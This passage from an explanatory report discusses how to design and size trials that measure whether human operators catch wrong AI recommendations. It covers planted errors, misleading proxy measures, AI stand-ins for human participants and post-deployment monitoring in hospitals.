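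Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and found that people followed the AI slightly too often, but that this did little to worsen their results. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal reasoner gained little from the people's answers. A short pilot in which people work without AI can reveal this problem before anyone pays for a full trial.

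The ideal score is hard to calculate when every case is different, because software given all the outcomes can find patterns even where none exist. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit from the individual cases and a lower limit after grouping similar ones.

### Keeping right and wrong advice apart

A trial that counted only the errors people caught would give the best score to an interface that made them reject everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends mixing planted errors with statements that are surprising but true, and counting how often people wrongly change those. It also gives a correction for small numbers of errors. Someone who catches three errors out of three has a detection rate of 100 per cent, which makes d′ infinite. The correction adds half an error to the number caught and one to the total, which gives 3.5 ÷ 4, or 87.5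 per cent.

Combined scores can hide a failure to catch errors, as the CSIRO experiment showed. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised the overall share of good decisions about whether to follow the AI by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

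*Beyond AI advice* used existing data to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. This was 4.5 points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, but 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The procedure was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. A hospital that mainly wants protection from the AI's mistakes might prefer to give people the AI's advice, despite the lower overall accuracy.

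### How many judgements a trial needs

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a new interface raises the error detection rate from 40 to 60 per cent. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive if there is no difference. The number of wrong recommendations that each group must judge is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

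The 0.5 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power. Smaller differences take far more judgements. Distinguishing 50 from 55 per cent would take about 1,560 per group.

If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, each group has to judge 1,940 cases (97 ÷ 0.05) to see 97 errors, which takes about 65 hours at two minutes a case. If the testers plant errors in a quarter of the cases, each group has to judge 388.

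The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but a careful doctor tends to be careful every time. If each operator judges m wrong recommendations, the number of judgements needed becomes

97 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where ρ measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (always the same). *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment in which an automated aid recommended the worse of two manoeuvres in eight trials. If its two groups were equal in size, the spread of the results implies a ρ of roughly 0.3.

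| Wrong recommendations per operator | Judgements per group | Operators per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 |
| 5 | 214 | 43 |
| 10 | 359 | 36 |
| 20 | 650 | 33 |

Once each operator judges about ten wrong recommendations, adding more cases hardly reduces the number of operators needed. A practical trial might therefore have 36 operators in each group, each judging 40 cases, ten of them with wrong recommendations. If that is too many people, each operator can use two interfaces, in random order and on different cases, so that testers can compare her performance on each. The trial also needs varied cases, because if all 36 operators judge the same ten errors, the result may depend on peculiarities of those ten.

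In the manoeuvre experiment, people followed wrong advice 61 per cent of the time with a display that showed more about the system and 51 per cent of the time without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small, with about 56 people, and could easily have missed a real increase in over-reliance.

### Planted errors change behaviour

Operators may be more alert in a test where one case in four contains an error than they would be at work. Matzen and colleagues varied the accuracy of simulated software from 50 to 95 per cent and found that people were less likely to notice its errors when it was very accurate.

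People also overlook rare things when no AI is involved. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and harmless. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51 per cent of the cancerous ones. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further, because each student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it. A hospital therefore cannot assume that adding reviewers will solve the problem.

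Schemmer and colleagues tested people with an AI that was wrong far more often than it would be in ordinary use. It identified fake hotel reviews with 86 per cent accuracy, but they chose the 16 test reviews so that it was wrong on half. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 per cent, while relative self-reliance changed little, from 72 to 69 per cent. This suggests that the highlights helped people accept good advice without making them accept more bad advice. It is uncertain whether the highlights would have the same effect at the AI's usual error rate of about one in seven.

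One way to test whether the error rate affects the share of errors operators catch is to run the trial at two rates, such as 10 and 30 per cent. If operators catch a smaller share at 10 per cent, they will probably catch an even smaller share at the natural rate of 5 per cent. The difference in detection rate between two interfaces is probably more dependable than either rate alone, though it may also change with the error rate.

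The testers should also recalculate the results using the error rate in real use before anyone makes a decision. Suppose the new interface raises the error detection rate from 40 to 60 per cent, and the share of right recommendations that operators reject from 5 to 8 per cent. In 1,000 real cases with 50 errors, operators would catch ten more errors but reject about 28 more right recommendations. Catching the extra errors may justify the extra rejections for drug doses, but not for routine letters.

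### Cheaper tests that mislead

A trust questionnaire costs much less than a trial. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's trust scores explained about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI. The scores modestly predict whether people will accept advice, but they do not show whether people accept the right advice, and a low score may even come from careful checking.

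Another common shortcut is to ask people to predict the AI's output, on the theory that someone who understands a system can do this. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared this with a real decision. Participants saw 24 plates of food, each with an AI's explanation, either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four pictures of similar plates. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether the AI would classify the fat content as above a certain level. In the other, people saw the AI's recommendation and decided for themselves whether the fat content was above that level.

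| | Ingredient list | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Own decisions correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |
| Type of explanation people trusted more when predicting | | ✓ |
| Type of explanation people trusted more when deciding | ✓ | |

The prediction task did not reveal that one type of explanation was better at helping people catch errors, and the trust ratings from the real task favored the worse type. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* also describes a small study in which 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. Interviewing doctors as they try out a new screen is a good way to find confusing labels, but it may not show how they will use the screen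 on a busy shift.

Online workers are also cheaper than doctors, and Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, online workers followed wrong advice more often than tutors did and rejected right advice less often, so a trial with online workers alone would have misjudged how often tutors make each error. Without AI, however, the tutors did no better than the online workers, so the difference may have come from confidence or age rather than skill.

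Even small departures from the real job can change a test's results. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) extended an earlier experiment on explanations under more realistic conditions and reached very different conclusions. Online workers are useful for finding faults in the test, but the final trial needs the people who will do the work, with their usual software and time limits.

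### AI models in place of people

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether AI models could stand in for human participants. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier human experiments and checked whether the models ranked the explanations as people had. The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, which is encouraging for a method that takes hours instead of months.

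The results are weaker for the question that matters to operators, which is when to rely on an AI. One of the five experiments addressed it. People had predicted incomes most accurately with examples of similar cases, less accurately without AI, and least accurately with an explanation of which details counted most. Only four of the 14 models reproduced this order exactly. Nine scored 0.5, which means they swapped two adjacent conditions in the ranking of three. A buyer who used such a ranking to choose between those two conditions would have picked the one in which people were less accurate.

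The experiment also had no condition with advice but no explanation, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. It measured overall accuracy, not how often the models rejected wrong advice. In a second task, sorting biographies by profession, the models did so well unaided that help could make little difference. This problem will probably get worse as models improve, because a stand-in that can already do the task doesn't need help.

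Models also don't get tired at the end of a night shift or skip checks to save effort. Kenny and colleagues say the method should complement tests with people, not replace them. A designer with ten draft screens could use models to choose three for a human trial, preferably drafts that differ greatly, since the models ranked those most reliably. Nobody should use the models' scores to estimate how many errors nurses will catch.

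### Monitoring after the system goes live

A trial tests one version of a system with one group of operators. After the trial, many organisations have only the acceptance rate, which doesn't measure how many errors staff catch, so they need to keep better records.

For each recommendation, the software should record the model version, what was on the screen, what the operator decided, how long she took and any reason she gave. Someone then has to add the right answer once it is known. A record that she opened the evidence is useful but does not prove that she checked it properly. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice even after opening information that was enough to show it was wrong.

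Reviewers also need to examine recommendations that operators accepted, because those include the errors operators missed. Suppose operators accept 950 of 1,000 recommendations and reject 50. Reviewers check all 50 rejections and find that 30 were justified. They also check a random 95 of the accepted recommendations and find two errors, which suggests about 20 among all 950. Operators therefore caught 30 of an estimated 50 errors, a detection rate of 60 per cent. But two errors are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent.

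Planting cases with known answers in operators' normal work shows more clearly whether they can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. On DiagnosUs, an online platform where people label medical images, organisers mix images with known answers into the rest and tell contributors how they did on them. Epping and colleagues ran an experiment there in which 20 per cent of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. Contributors missed fewer of these cells when half of the known images were cancerous than when only 20 per cent were, so the known images trained people as well as testing them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets with feedback also increase false alarms, so reviewers should keep counting those too.

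A hospital has to be more careful than a labelling platform, because a fake sepsis alert could draw a nurse away from a real patient. It can test nurses on past cases in a short monthly session, or have the software reveal that an alert was fake as soon as the nurse decides and before she acts. Staff should know that they are being tested, and managers should use the results to improve the system rather than to punish individuals.

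The hospital should repeat the full trial after a new model version, a redesigned screen, a different alert threshold, use with a new type of patient, or a large increase in workload. It should also run the trial again after several months of ordinary use, because Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance changes over time. Even an upgrade that makes the system more accurate calls for a new trial, because operators may become less watchful. If the upgrade reduces wrong recommendations from 50 to 30 in every 1,000, but the error detection rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent, operators accept 21 errors instead of 20.
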